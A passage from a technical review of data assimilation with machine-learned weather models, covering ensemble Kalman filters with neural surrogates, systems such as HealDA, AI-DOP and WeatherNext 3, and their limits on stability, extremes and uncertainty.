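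and the error settles at or below $c(\epsilon+\delta)/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.8 and each cycle adds 0.1, the limit is $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$.

Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek first prove this for an idealised filter that corresponds to an infinite ensemble, then show that a finite ensemble stays close to it. The second step needs the $6k$ members because a smaller ensemble might have almost no variance in some observed direction, which would make the gain there too small.

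Weather centres are far from meeting this condition, since ten million observations would require 60 million members. The proof also leaves out localisation, which lets practical systems run with far fewer members.

### The test on Lorenz 96

Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek tested the theorem on a Lorenz 96 system with 60 variables, 40 of them observed. They used 50 ensemble members, although the theorem requires 240. They trained the surrogate, a neural network with about 30,000 parameters, on three different amounts of data.

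| Training examples | Surrogate error $\delta$ | Average filter error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

The filter error is the length of the error vector over all 60 variables, so 0.99 corresponds to about 0.13 per variable. Without observations, all three networks had large errors by time 4, even when they started from a perfect initial state, whereas the filters, which used observations, were still tracking the system at time 25.

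Filter error fell as the surrogates improved. The last improvement cut $\delta$ by two thirds but filter error by only 15%, perhaps because observation noise had become the main source of error.

The theorem covers only the mean, so a filter can satisfy it and still greatly underestimate its own error. Suppose an unobserved variable's error is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, and the surrogate then adds 0.1 to it. Every member ends up 0.5 too high. The differences among the members are also multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so they shrink toward zero, and inflation does not restore them because this filter adds it only in the observed directions. The filter's estimated uncertainty for the variable would then be close to zero, even though its estimate is wrong by 0.5.

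### Two years of real observations

Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation*, built ClimaX-LETKF, which combines the learned weather model ClimaX with a version of the ensemble Kalman filter that updates each grid point from nearby observations. They trained ClimaX on data from 2006 to 2015, on a coarse grid of 64 by 32 points. They then ran a 20-member ensemble through 2016 and 2017 with no physics-based model in the cycle, assimilating real balloon, aircraft, surface and satellite-wind observations every six hours.

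With suitable inflation, the system stayed stable for the full two years, even though the same model could not run for even one year without assimilation.

The choice of inflation method mattered more than usual. Takeshima and colleagues compared two methods that restore some of the spread lost in the update. *Relaxation to prior spread* rescales each member's deviation from the mean, while *relaxation to prior perturbation* blends it with the same member's deviation before the update:

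$$\sigma^a \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^a + \alpha\,\sigma^b \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta x^a_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\delta x^a_i + \alpha\,\delta x^b_i$$

Suppose one member's background is 2 units above the mean in both pressure and wind, a combination the model can sustain, and the update changes these deviations to +1 and −0.5. Blending with $\alpha = 0.9$ gives +1.9 and +1.75, close to the original combination. If the update halved the spread of both variables, rescaling with $\alpha = 1.2$ multiplies both deviations by 2.2 to give +2.2 and −1.1, which enlarges the mismatch between pressure and wind.

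Physics-based models usually run better with rescaling, but ClimaX was more accurate and more stable with blending. It worked best with $\alpha = 0.9$, compared with about 0.8 in physics-based systems. With rescaling at $\alpha = 1.3$, errors jumped in early 2016 even though the spread had not fallen, which points to physical imbalance rather than ordinary filter divergence. Takeshima and colleagues conclude that learned models are worse than physics-based ones at returning an unbalanced state to a physically realistic one.

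At the best setting, the global average spread was close to the global average error, but the spread was too large in low and middle latitudes, over Greenland and Antarctica, and over high-latitude oceans. It tended to be too small over land, especially in the lower layers.

Temperature errors at 500 hPa were small in the tropics, fairly low over the well-observed land of the Northern Hemisphere, and much larger in the far south, where observations are very sparse. Across the grid, the correlation between error and number of observations was −0.45 for east–west wind and −0.31 for temperature, but only −0.15 for surface pressure. Pressure errors were large over Russia and northern Canada despite dense observations, probably because the model's terrain differs from the real terrain there. More observations of the same kind would not remove this representation error.

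In five-day forecasts from January 2017, the spread grew more slowly than the error, so the ensemble became more overconfident with time. Assimilation runs with 40 members gave similar results to those with 20, so sampling error is probably not the main cause of the mismatch. Takeshima and colleagues measured all errors against data derived from ERA5, which also supplied the training data, so errors in ERA5 would not show up.

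### Noise from the analysis

Sparse observations are a harder test for the filter. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues, 2024) used only surface pressure observations, so the filter had to infer the rest of the atmosphere from ensemble correlations, such as the one between surface pressure and the height of the 500 hPa level.

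Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, two widely used learned models, produced grid-scale noise in their analysis increments, and GraphCast's run diverged. SFNO, another learned model, produced less noise. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, developed a wave-like instability. According to Takeshima and colleagues, Slivinski's group stabilised an assimilation cycle that used a purely learned model by filtering out the finest scales.

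Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, offer a likely explanation. They ran eight learned models for two years without observations. Four never blew up in the variables they tracked, but FourCastNet blew up after about 10 days and GraphCast after about a year. In GraphCast and AIFS, the instability began with too much energy at small scales.

They also added random noise to the starting state, as large as each variable's normal variation. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and returned to realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced it but settled into unrealistic fields, and the noise severely disturbed the forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS. Analyses contain much weaker noise, but each assimilation cycle adds some, so a model that amplifies it may eventually fail.

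A model that smooths away small differences between ensemble members reduces the ensemble's spread, and it may discard the filter's correct adjustments along with the noise. In another test, Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS a January atmosphere with a June date. Within days, both models had moved towards June weather. Their dynamics can therefore override the starting state when it conflicts with the seasonal patterns learned in training.

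### Small errors that grow too slowly

In the atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster than large ones. They begin in small-scale motions, which change quickly, and then spread to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and learned models largely fail to reproduce it.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) compares learned models with two physics-based ones. The smallest differences between forecasts grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but not in the learned ones. Larger differences showed similar exponential growth over several days in both kinds of model.

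*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that Selz and Craig had found the same fault in Pangu-Weather and Aurora. The 2026 study tested four newer models designed to produce ensembles. These models reproduced the spread of errors to larger scales, but still reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026), Beucler, Neelin and colleagues trace the problem partly to the analyses used as training data.

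How a learned model affects a filter depends on how much the ensemble members differ. If they differ a lot, the learned ensemble may widen at about the right rate. If the ensemble has become too narrow, a physics-based model can restore some spread by itself, but a learned one may not.

Suppose the observation error variance is 1 and the actual error variance doubles between analyses, but the ensemble's variance grows by only 20%. The ensemble's background variance then settles at $(1.2-1) \times 1 = 0.2$, which gives a gain of $1/6$. Each analysis keeps $(5/6)^2$, or 69%, of the actual error variance, and the next forecast doubles it. The error variance therefore grows by about 39% per cycle until the forecast has no skill. Multiplying the background variance by $2/1.2 = 1.67$ would restore the correct gain of 0.5. Takeshima and colleagues similarly needed stronger relaxation than physics-based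 systems do, and they attribute this partly to their model being less chaotic.

A model with slow error growth can still forecast well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* presents the slow growth as a puzzle, because the same learned models forecast more accurately than long-standing arguments about predictability allow.

### Accurate forecasts with wrong derivatives

4D-Var needs the derivatives of the forecast with respect to the starting state. Software can compute these automatically for a neural network, so nobody has to write an adjoint model. Beucler and colleagues count this as an advantage of learned models.

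However, a network can forecast accurately and still have wrong derivatives. Suppose the true rule multiplies a number by 0.9 at each step, and the network has learned

$$M^s(x) = 0.9x + 0.01\sin(100x)$$

Its forecasts are never wrong by more than 0.01, so training on forecast errors would hardly penalise it. But its derivative is $0.9 + \cos(100x)$, which ranges from −0.1 to 1.9 when it should always be 0.9. Where the derivative is negative, 4D-Var would move the starting value in the wrong direction.

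An ensemble Kalman filter suffers less from this fault because it compares whole forecasts. Two members that start 1 unit apart give a slope between 0.88 and 0.92, but members only 0.01 apart would give slopes almost as bad as the derivative.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist examined learned weather models in *Evaluating machine learning weather models for data assimilation* (2026), which *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model* (2026) cites. Their subtitle refers to "fundamental limitations in tangent linear and adjoint properties". The tangent linear and the adjoint are the model's derivatives run forwards and backwards in time, respectively. Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek also warn that the adjoints of learned models can behave unphysically.

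Beucler and colleagues cite more encouraging recent work, in which gradients from learned models gave physically meaningful sensitivities for extreme events with much less computation than traditional adjoints. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used such gradients to find small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, Fiona turned west and became a storm like Hurricane Sandy, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They found similar changes for four other hurricanes.

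The gradients were therefore good enough to steer the learned model, but 4D-Var also needs the real atmosphere to respond the same way. Otherwise the optimiser can fit the observations by exploiting quirks of the network, and the resulting starting state may be further from the truth.

### Storms unlike the training data

The theorem requires the surrogate's error to stay below $\delta$ throughout the bounded region, including in states that rarely occur. Training makes a model accurate mainly in common states. Even in the Lorenz 96 experiment, Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek estimated $\delta$ from 1,000 randomly chosen points on a long run, a sample that could easily miss rare states.

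In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested learned forecasting on tropical cyclones stronger than any in the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) lists their study among those that found substantial shortcomings in forecasts of severe cyclones and record-breaking weather. A model that forecasts well on average can still fail on rare events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

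Newer models have done better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* evaluates three models that produce ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. On a score that rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread, the two models it treats as operational improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. This result does not overturn the 2025 finding, because an average over 178 cyclones can improve while the strongest storms remain a problem.

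Storm intensity is still a weakness. The distribution of intensities in the operational models stayed close to ERA5's, even after further training on ECMWF's higher-resolution analyses. Beucler and colleagues note that ERA5 misrepresents cyclone intensity and that learned models also predict it poorly. In their example, Typhoon Saola in 2023, a small statistical correction recovered much of the skill for maximum wind and minimum pressure, so the forecasts contained useful information about intensity but were miscalibrated.

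A filter could include such a correction in its observation operator. If a model's storms peak at 50 metres per second where real ones reach 70, the operator would convert the model's 50 to 70 before comparing it with observations, so the filter would not treat the whole difference as an error in the state. This would not help if the model cannot sustain the storm at all, because each analysis would strengthen the storm and each forecast would weaken it again, much as the coarse Gulf Stream model lost its vortices between observations.

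### Keeping a few physics-based runs

A filter can use a learned model without relying on it completely. van der Voort and colleagues combine a few runs of a physics-based model with many runs of a surrogate in a *multi-fidelity* ensemble Kalman filter. Each physics-based run $X$ has a matching surrogate run $\hat U$ that starts from a similar state, and there is also a large, independent set of surrogate runs $U$. The filter combines them as

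$$Z = X - \lambda(\hat U - U)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the surrogate contributes. A bias that affects all surrogate runs equally cancels in the difference $\hat U - U$. The matched runs reveal how much of the sampling error in the small ensemble the surrogate can predict, and the large set corrects for it.

If all three sets have variance $\sigma^2$ and the matched runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the best $\lambda$ gives the estimated mean a sampling variance of

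$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N_X}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N_U}{N_U+N_X}\right)$$

With 10 physics-based runs, 200 independent surrogate runs and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is as precise as one from about 44 physics-based runs. If the correlation is 0.5, that number falls to about 13.

In an unusual state, adding the surrogate could make the estimate worse. If the correlation fell to zero while $\lambda$ stayed at the best value for a correlation of 0.9, the estimate would be less accurate than one from the six physics-based runs alone.

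van der Voort and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, an extended Lorenz model and a simplified model of large-scale flow. It was more accurate than replacing the physics-based model entirely, and more accurate than an ordinary ensemble Kalman filter with the same computing budget. They assumed that the physics-based model was perfect, however, which favours any method that keeps it.

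### Filtering in a latent space

Some researchers also run the filter in a latent space. An encoder compresses the physical state $x$ into a short latent vector $z$, the filter forecasts and updates $z$, and a decoder converts the result back to a physical state. This reduces computation, and an engineer can train the latent space to suit the filter. Beucler and colleagues consider this approach promising for global weather, because relationships learned from data can spread information from observations to other variables and regions.

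Tong, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Latent Auto-Encoder Ensemble Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Data Assimilation*, train a latent space in which the Kalman filter's assumptions hold approximately. The dynamics and the observation operator are both linear there:

$$z_k = A z_{k-1}, \qquad \tilde y_k = H z_k + \tilde\eta_k$$

Here $\tilde y_k$ is an encoded observation and $\tilde\eta_k$ its error. Training first fits the encoder $E$, the decoder $D$ and the matrix $A$ by minimising a weighted sum of three errors:

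$$\lVert D(E(x_k)) - x_k\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert D(AE(x_k)) - x_{k+1}\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert AE(x_k) - E(x_{k+1})\rVert^2$$

Three loss terms encourage the decoder to recover the state, the decoded forecast to match the next state, and the latent forecast to match the encoding of that next state. A fourth term penalizes $A$ for stretching any vector. Training then freezes these parts and fits a second encoder for the observations. In tests on nonlinear and chaotic systems, the method was more accurate and more stable than a standard ensemble Kalman filter and earlier latent-space filters, and it needed a similar amount of computation.

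The penalty on $A$ keeps forecasts from growing without bound, but it also limits what the ensemble can represent. Errors in a chaotic system grow, but if $A$ never stretches a vector, two latent forecasts can never move further apart. The engineer then has to add noise or inflation to supply the latent spread.

Encoding the observations also changes their errors. Suppose the encoder squares readings that have a standard error of 1. The error in the latent space is then about 10 for a reading near 5 and about 20 for a reading near 10, so a single fixed $R$ would be wrong for at least one of them.

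*LD-EnFF* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets the latent observation error vary with the state. One network predicts the noise-free observations for a given latent state. A second network encodes the actual observations and estimates the encoding's uncertainty. The filter combines this uncertainty with the instrument noise to calculate how well each candidate state fits the observations.

Their update moves samples gradually from a starting distribution towards the forecast distribution, without using the Kalman formula. The new observation redirects the samples towards the states that fit it best. The samples can also include uncertain physical parameters, such as how turbulent a flow is. In one version, Tian and colleagues had to add a small disturbance so that the constant parameters could change during the update. Ordinary filters need artificial noise for a similar reason.

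The method was tested on a turbulent flow, a tsunami and an atmospheric model, all with sparse and noisy observations. In each test, it had the lowest average error in the final state among a broad range of filters. That measure does not show whether the spread matched the error.

Both latent-space methods were trained on complete states from simulations, but real systems rarely provide complete states. Both also keep their networks fixed during assimilation, so new observations can only move the estimate within the latent space or adjust a listed parameter. If the system enters a state that the decoder cannot produce, the filter can only return the closest state that the decoder can produce.

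## Can a neural network do the assimilation itself?

Researchers have also tried three ways of using a neural network to replace the analysis step. A *learned analysis operator* takes a background and new observations and returns an analysis, as a Kalman filter does. An *observation-to-analysis network* produces an analysis from recent observations alone. *Direct observation prediction* skips the analysis and forecasts what the instruments will measure next.

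One motive is to reduce computing, since assimilation takes about 40% of the computing in ECMWF's operational forecasting, according to Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) in *HealDA*. Another is that assimilation depends on error covariances, which *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024) describes as large, complex and often poorly known. Nobody has to specify these covariances for a network that learns from data.

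### Learning the analysis step

Bocquet, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the performance of data assimilation neural networks for chaotic dynamics*, replaced the Kalman update with a network $a_\theta$:

$$x^a = x^b + a_\theta\bigl(x^b,\; H^T R^{-1}(y - Hx^b)\bigr)$$

The network takes as input the background and the innovations, with the innovations divided by the observation error variance and mapped onto the model's grid. Training runs many cycles of forecast and analysis on simulated data and minimises the squared distance between the analyses and the true states. The gradient has to pass back through many cycles, because each correction affects the later ones. When it passed back through five cycles or fewer, the network did not learn how background errors vary from day to day.

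On the 40-variable Lorenz 96 model, with every variable observed and a noise standard deviation of 1, a well-tuned ensemble Kalman filter typically has an error of 0.18 to 0.20. Methods with a fixed background covariance have an error of about 0.40. The learned operator was as accurate as the ensemble filter, although it carried forward only one forecast and used no inflation.

This is surprising because the ensemble normally supplies the estimate of how uncertain the background is each day. Suppose the background error variance is 4 on stormy days and 0.25 on calm ones, both equally common, and the observation error variance is 1. The best gain is 0.8 on stormy days and 0.2 on calm ones, which gives an average analysis error variance of 0.5. If the gain must be the same every day, the best value is 0.68, and the average analysis error variance rises to 0.68. A network that can identify stormy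 days from the background can apply the right gain without an ensemble.

Bocquet and colleagues argue that the learned operator does something similar. In a chaotic system, the directions in which errors grow depend on the current state, so a network can learn to infer the error covariance from the background. A theorem establishes this dependence for the system itself, but its extension to a whole assimilation cycle with noisy observations is still a conjecture.

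Their experiments support the explanation. A version that explicitly estimated a covariance from the background and then applied the linear Kalman update had an error of 0.19. When they gave the network only the innovations, without the background, the error rose to about 0.38. Networks trained on 40 variables also worked on rings of other sizes, which suggests that they recognise local patterns rather than memorising whole states.

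With longer intervals between observations, the background errors become less Gaussian, and the version with the linear update did worse than the ensemble Kalman filter. The full network roughly matched a stronger ensemble method that solves a nonlinear optimisation problem at every analysis. The network had learned to respond more than proportionally to large innovations.

The conditions were favorable, with a perfect forecast model, training on the true states, and about 260,000 simulated trajectories in the standard configuration. If half the instruments in the observing network failed yesterday, today's background is less accurate but may look just as plausible. An ensemble's spread would have grown during the outage, but the learned operator can infer the lost accuracy only from the size of today's innovations.

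### From observations to an analysis

HealDA produces a global analysis on a grid of about 1 degree from 24 hours of observations, roughly ten million measurements. A separate encoder for each type of instrument combines the readings with their position, time and viewing angle, and a transformer then estimates the state of the whole atmosphere. Gupta and colleagues trained it to reproduce ERA5. HealDA takes less than a second on one graphics processor, while ECMWF's ensemble of analyses takes about an hour on roughly 1,800 computing nodes.

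They compared it with ECMWF's ensemble and four other learned systems, two of which appear in the table below. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* presents Aardvark Weather as one model that replaces the entire forecasting pipeline. FuXi Weather also uses a background from its previous forecast, so its analysis step is closer to a learned analysis operator. HealDA supplies only the analysis, and the forecasts here come from the learned model FourCastNet 3. The errors are root-mean-square differences from ERA5, with the pressure-level figures converted to metres:

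| | Test year and grid | 500 hPa height, initial | 500 hPa height, day 5 | 850 hPa temperature, initial | 850 hPa temperature, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 2022, 1° | 2.7 m | 29 m | 0.71°C | 1.6°C |
| HealDA | 2022, about 1° | 4.8 m | 33 m | 0.70°C | 1.8°C |
| Aardvark | 2018, 1.5° | 6.3 m | 46 m | 0.94°C | 2.2°C |
| FuXi Weather | 2023–24, 0.25° | 8.2 m | 40 m | 1.0°C | 2.1°C |

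Only the first two rows use the same year and nearly the same grid. Gupta and colleagues read the Aardvark and FuXi values off published graphs. The five-day figures for those two systems come from single forecasts, while the other two come from ensemble means, which usually have smaller errors.

Using ERA5 as the reference also favours ECMWF's operational analysis, because the two share observations and much of their software. But HealDA was trained to imitate ERA5, so one might expect its analyses to be closer to ERA5 than ECMWF's are. The table is consistent with a check against later observations, in which six-hour forecasts from HealDA's analyses were slightly worse than those from ERA5 for every variable tested, most clearly for winds high in the troposphere.

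### How the initial error limits the forecast

Gupta and colleagues describe forecast error after time $t$ as

$$\lVert \delta x_t \rVert \approx \lVert \delta x_0 \rVert\, e^{(\lambda + \delta\lambda)t}$$

where $\delta x_0$ is the initial error, $\lambda$ is the atmosphere's own rate of error growth and $\delta\lambda$ is the change in that rate due to the forecast model. If errors double every day, an initial error 50% too large costs $\log_2 1.5 = 0.58$ days, or about 14 hours, at every lead time. An initial error twice as large costs a full day. The formula stops applying when errors become large and their growth slows.

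To separate the two effects, they ran the same forecast models from ERA5 and from HealDA. Starting from HealDA shortened the useful forecast by up to 12–18 hours for FourCastNet 3, about 12 hours for Aurora and 18–24 hours for FengWu. None of these models had been trained on HealDA's analyses, yet their errors grew at nearly the same rate from either start, so the loss came mainly from HealDA's less accurate initial conditions.

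Forecast accuracy depends on more than the size of the initial error. HealDA and ECMWF began with almost the same temperature error at 850 hPa, but HealDA's forecast was worse by day 5. Part of that gap could come from the different forecast models. HealDA's analysis was also too smooth, which reduces its small-scale errors, but it had larger errors in weather systems about 1,000 km across, where forecast errors grow most.

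At those large scales, HealDA did much better on a training year than on 2022, a sign of overfitting. Weather travels a limited distance in six hours, so a forecast model can treat separate regions as nearly independent examples. An observation-to-analysis network has to infer the whole globe at once, so it gets far fewer examples from the 7,300 days in twenty years of data. Adding a background improved HealDA's analyses by only about 10% when the system ran in a cycle, so Gupta and colleagues left it out.

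In a workshop talk, *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, Penny (2026) calls such networks sophisticated interpolators. He compares them to a 1959 method that spread each observation over nearby grid points, and warns that they can fill gaps with invented, physically unbalanced sharp features. HealDA's main fault at small scales was too little detail, and its analyses did not make forecast errors grow faster. This is some evidence against Penny's objection, but only for learned forecast models, because a physics-based model might react differently to the same analyses.

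A network trained to imitate ERA5 will also tend to inherit its errors. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes ObsCast, a regional system that avoids this by learning its gridded analyses from weather stations alone.

### Forecasting without an analysis

ECMWF's AI-DOP uses neither ERA5 nor any other analysis. It learns to predict observations from earlier observations, which *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026) writes as estimating

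$$p(y_{k+1} \mid y_k, y_{k-1}, \dots, y_{k-m})$$

ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026) reported a prototype that runs in real time. An encoder turns the observations into a latent state, a processor moves that state forward, and a decoder converts it into predicted measurements. The system steps through the latest 30 hours of data in five six-hour windows and then continues without observations. ECMWF runs two versions every day, with grids of about 100 km and 30 km, and can produce a forecast within minutes after the latest data arrive.

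*Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* (Rivera, 2026) notes that the analysis disappears as a product, but the network still has to combine scattered measurements into some picture of the current atmosphere. ECMWF describes the encoder as a learned data assimilation function and the decoder as a set of learned observation operators.

Starting afresh from 30 hours of data loses some older information. In a filter that holds its forecast constant, an observation from $n$ cycles ago has a weight of $K(1-K)^n$, where $K$ is the gain. The latest five observations carry 99.97% of the weight when the gain is 0.8, but only 67% when it is 0.2. A short window should therefore matter most where observations are sparse or inaccurate and a conventional system relies on its background.

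Bocquet and colleagues find their Lorenz 96 results encouraging. They argue that GraphDOP, an earlier AI-DOP model that takes in 12 hours of observations, must construct its own background internally, including an estimate of the background's uncertainty. They infer this from a much smaller system, and GraphDOP never outputs such a background.

Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, computed the derivative of a GraphDOP forecast with respect to each input observation, the same kind of sensitivity that an adjoint model gives in 4D-Var. For a 12-hour temperature forecast at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, they examined one satellite channel that responds to temperature in the lower atmosphere. The sensitivities were weak early in training, but after 50,000 steps they formed a clear pattern, strongest to the west of the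 island, where its weather usually comes from.

Another test used the remains of Hurricane Martin, which hit Ireland on 8 November 2022. In the 24-hour forecast, surface pressure over Ireland depended most on water-vapour readings just to the west, around the storm. In the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, which started earlier, it depended most on readings farther west, around the low-pressure systems present at the time. GraphDOP therefore seems to track moving weather systems, although Laloyaux and colleagues say their interpretation needs more work.

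The paper also compares the model's attention mechanism with localisation. Both limit how far an observation's influence can reach, but an engineer usually sets localisation by distance, whereas the network learns its attention weights from data. Sensible sensitivities show that the network uses observations from the right places, but not that it gives each instrument the right weight. Checking that would require a comparison with the instrument's actual errors.

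Observations alone may also leave out information that an analysis contains. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) tested a model that predicts satellite images from earlier images. A version that also received winds, temperature and humidity from ERA5 was more accurate at every lead time, and the images-only version developed a cold bias. AI-DOP uses observations from many more instruments, including those on balloons and aircraft, so its disadvantage could be smaller.

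### Adding raw observations to an analysis

Google's WeatherNext 3, which is already operational, still relies on the analysis but also takes in satellite images. Global analyses come out every six hours and several hours late, while images from geostationary satellites arrive within about an hour (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*). At 14:00 UTC, for example, the newest available ECMWF analysis is from 06:00. The model takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and hourly satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00.

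In data assimilation terms, the forecast for 08:00 acts as the background and the images as newer observations, but the network combines them without an explicit gain. The network can start a new forecast every hour. The fresh images improve short-range forecasts, especially of rain and other fast-changing weather.

WeatherNext 3 also learns to predict measurements at weather stations. Training on these measurements left the model with strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour, which made up for the missing observations with values from a physics-based system (ERA5 or ECMWF's analyses and short forecasts).

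### When an instrument fails or changes

HealDA's 2022 dataset lacked some microwave satellite instruments for periods of up to a month, probably because of a processing mistake, which provided an unplanned test of missing data. Errors in most variables rose by only 5–10%, but errors in humidity and pressure-level heights spiked more. HealDA marks missing data explicitly, which helps. Gupta and colleagues note that a conventional system would also have a background forecast carrying information from before the outage.

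An instrument that keeps reporting but becomes less accurate is harder to handle, because nothing marks the change. Take the thermometer example again, with a background variance of 4 and an observation error variance that rises from 1 to 16:

| Treatment of the worse thermometer | Gain | Analysis error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Network keeps the gain it learned | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| Ignore the thermometer | 0 | 4 |
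| Learned operator receives the innovation divided by the new $R$ | 0.05 | 3.65 |
| Kalman filter with the new $R$ | 0.2 | 3.2 |

A network that learned the old error variance in training produces an estimate much worse than the background. An operator that takes $R$ as an input, like that of Bocquet and colleagues, would reduce the influence of the innovation when given the new $R$, even if it had learned its other weights at the old noise level. Someone would still have to notice the fault and supply the new $R$. If a network does not take $R$ as an input, an engineer can remove the instrument or retrain the network, but cannot directly reduce the instrument's influence.

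The fault may also be harder to detect. Conventional centres check observations against a background forecast from a physics-based model, but ECMWF (2025) ruled that AI-DOP should use no fields from such models, even for quality control. AI-DOP could compare new readings with its own predictions, but if it had already learned to follow a slowly drifting instrument, its predictions might match the faulty readings. The real-time team lists quality control and changes in the observing system among its main challenges.

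New instruments come into use regularly. A European weather satellite launched in August 2025, soon to be called Metop-D, already contributes to ECMWF's forecasts, as Duncan, Lonitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Early exploitation of EUMETSAT’s Metop-D satellite*. In a conventional system, engineers must do substantial work to provide an observation operator, error estimates and bias corrections for each new instrument. A network needs past observations to train on, and a new instrument has none. Though they have not tested this, Gupta and colleagues expect HealDA to accept a new satellite whose channels resemble those it was trained on, but to need a new encoder and some further training for other kinds of instrument.

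### From reanalysis to live data

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, but even its preliminary version arrives about five days late. Live forecasts therefore start from other analyses, whose averages, fine-scale detail and physical balances differ slightly from ERA5's. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, October 2026) uses observations to adapt a live analysis to a model trained on ERA5.

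Their method, DADA, changes the starting state and leaves the forecast model alone. It begins six hours before the analysis time $T$ and looks for a correction $\Delta x$ that minimises

$$\ell\bigl(y_T,\, H(M(x^b+\Delta x))\bigr) + \ell\bigl(y_{T+6},\, H(M^2(x^b+\Delta x))\bigr)$$

Here $M$ is a six-hour forecast by the learned model, $M^2$ is two such forecasts in a row, $H$ is a learned observation operator and $\ell$ measures the misfit. The corrected forecast for time $T$ becomes the new analysis. The calculation resembles 4D-Var, and automatic differentiation supplies the gradient.

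Seo and colleagues started five forecast models from HealDA and from the analyses of the US Global Forecast System (GFS). Forecasts from either source generally had larger errors than forecasts from ERA5, and DADA removed a substantial part of the difference, most clearly at short range. DADA also recovered much of the skill when the models started from only the average weather for the month, although those forecasts were still worse than the ones from ERA5.

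To check that the method responds to observations rather than simply reproducing ERA5, they raised or lowered artificial temperature readings over Tibet by up to 5 degrees. The analysis moved in the same direction and roughly in proportion, and it changed very little elsewhere.

These results do not show that the adapted analyses are closer to the real atmosphere. The learned operator describes how observations relate to ERA5, so it can absorb ERA5's biases. If the true temperature is 20°C and ERA5 is always 1 degree too cold, the operator learns to add 1 degree. Given a correct analysis of 20°C, it predicts a reading of 21°C, and the real reading of 20°C then pulls the analysis down to 19°C. A model trained on ERA5 may forecast better from that value, and the change would appear as an improvement in a test against ERA5, such as the one Seo and colleagues used.

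The main experiments also used observations from up to six hours after the analysis time, so part of the gain comes from data that a live system would have to wait for. In supplementary tests, extending the window improved the forecasts further.

The alternative is to retrain the network when the source of its inputs changes. ECMWF introduced a new version of its forecasting system on 12 May 2026, and Rasp and colleagues included experimental data from that version, going back to January, when they trained the operational WeatherNext 3. ECMWF expects to publish the first data from ERA6, the successor to ERA5, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026), so the reference will change again for networks and observation operators fitted to ERA5.

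### Uncertainty about the present

None of these systems has been shown to give a calibrated uncertainty for the present state of the real atmosphere. HealDA produces a single analysis, and all 16 FourCastNet 3 forecasts start from it, so their initial spread is zero even though the error in the 500 hPa height is nearly 5 metres. The forecast model adds spread later, but Gupta and colleagues found that the ensemble was still too narrow at short lead times. The GraphDOP model that Laloyaux and colleagues studied was trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average outcome and does not require an estimate of uncertainty.

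WeatherNext 3 comes closer, because its 64 ensemble members differ through random noise inside the network and its training score rewards a suitable spread as well as accuracy. In the 14:00 example, its first six-hour step ends at the present, so the ensemble gives a range of estimates for the current weather. But training fits the spread to errors on the training data, and errors on new data are larger. If they are 20% larger, the ratio of spread to error falls from 1 to 0.83. Rasp and colleagues compensate by randomly switching off parts of the network in each member, which widens the ensemble. The training score treats each place and variable separately, so it does not directly measure the correlations that a filter would need to correct unobserved variables.

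Another system, Huracan, has a stochastic analysis network as well as a stochastic forecast model. Gupta and colleagues report that its forecasts score as well as or better than ECMWF's ensemble for most variables. However, each system was scored against its own analysis, and a smooth analysis makes forecasts look better. They found that the choice of reference can shift apparent skill by about a day.

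Bocquet and colleagues can recover an error covariance from their learned operator, and in Lorenz 96 its main directions closely match those of a well-tuned ensemble filter. Penny doubts that learned spread can do this for the atmosphere. He calls the spread of machine-learned ensembles a "Library of Past Errors" rather than a simulation of today's instabilities. The Lorenz 96 result suggests that past errors can be enough when there are very many of them and the observing conditions stay the same. The atmospheric record is much shorter, and a spread learned from years of full satellite coverage would probably be too narrow during an outage.

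## Can assimilation keep the world models of robots and agents accurate?

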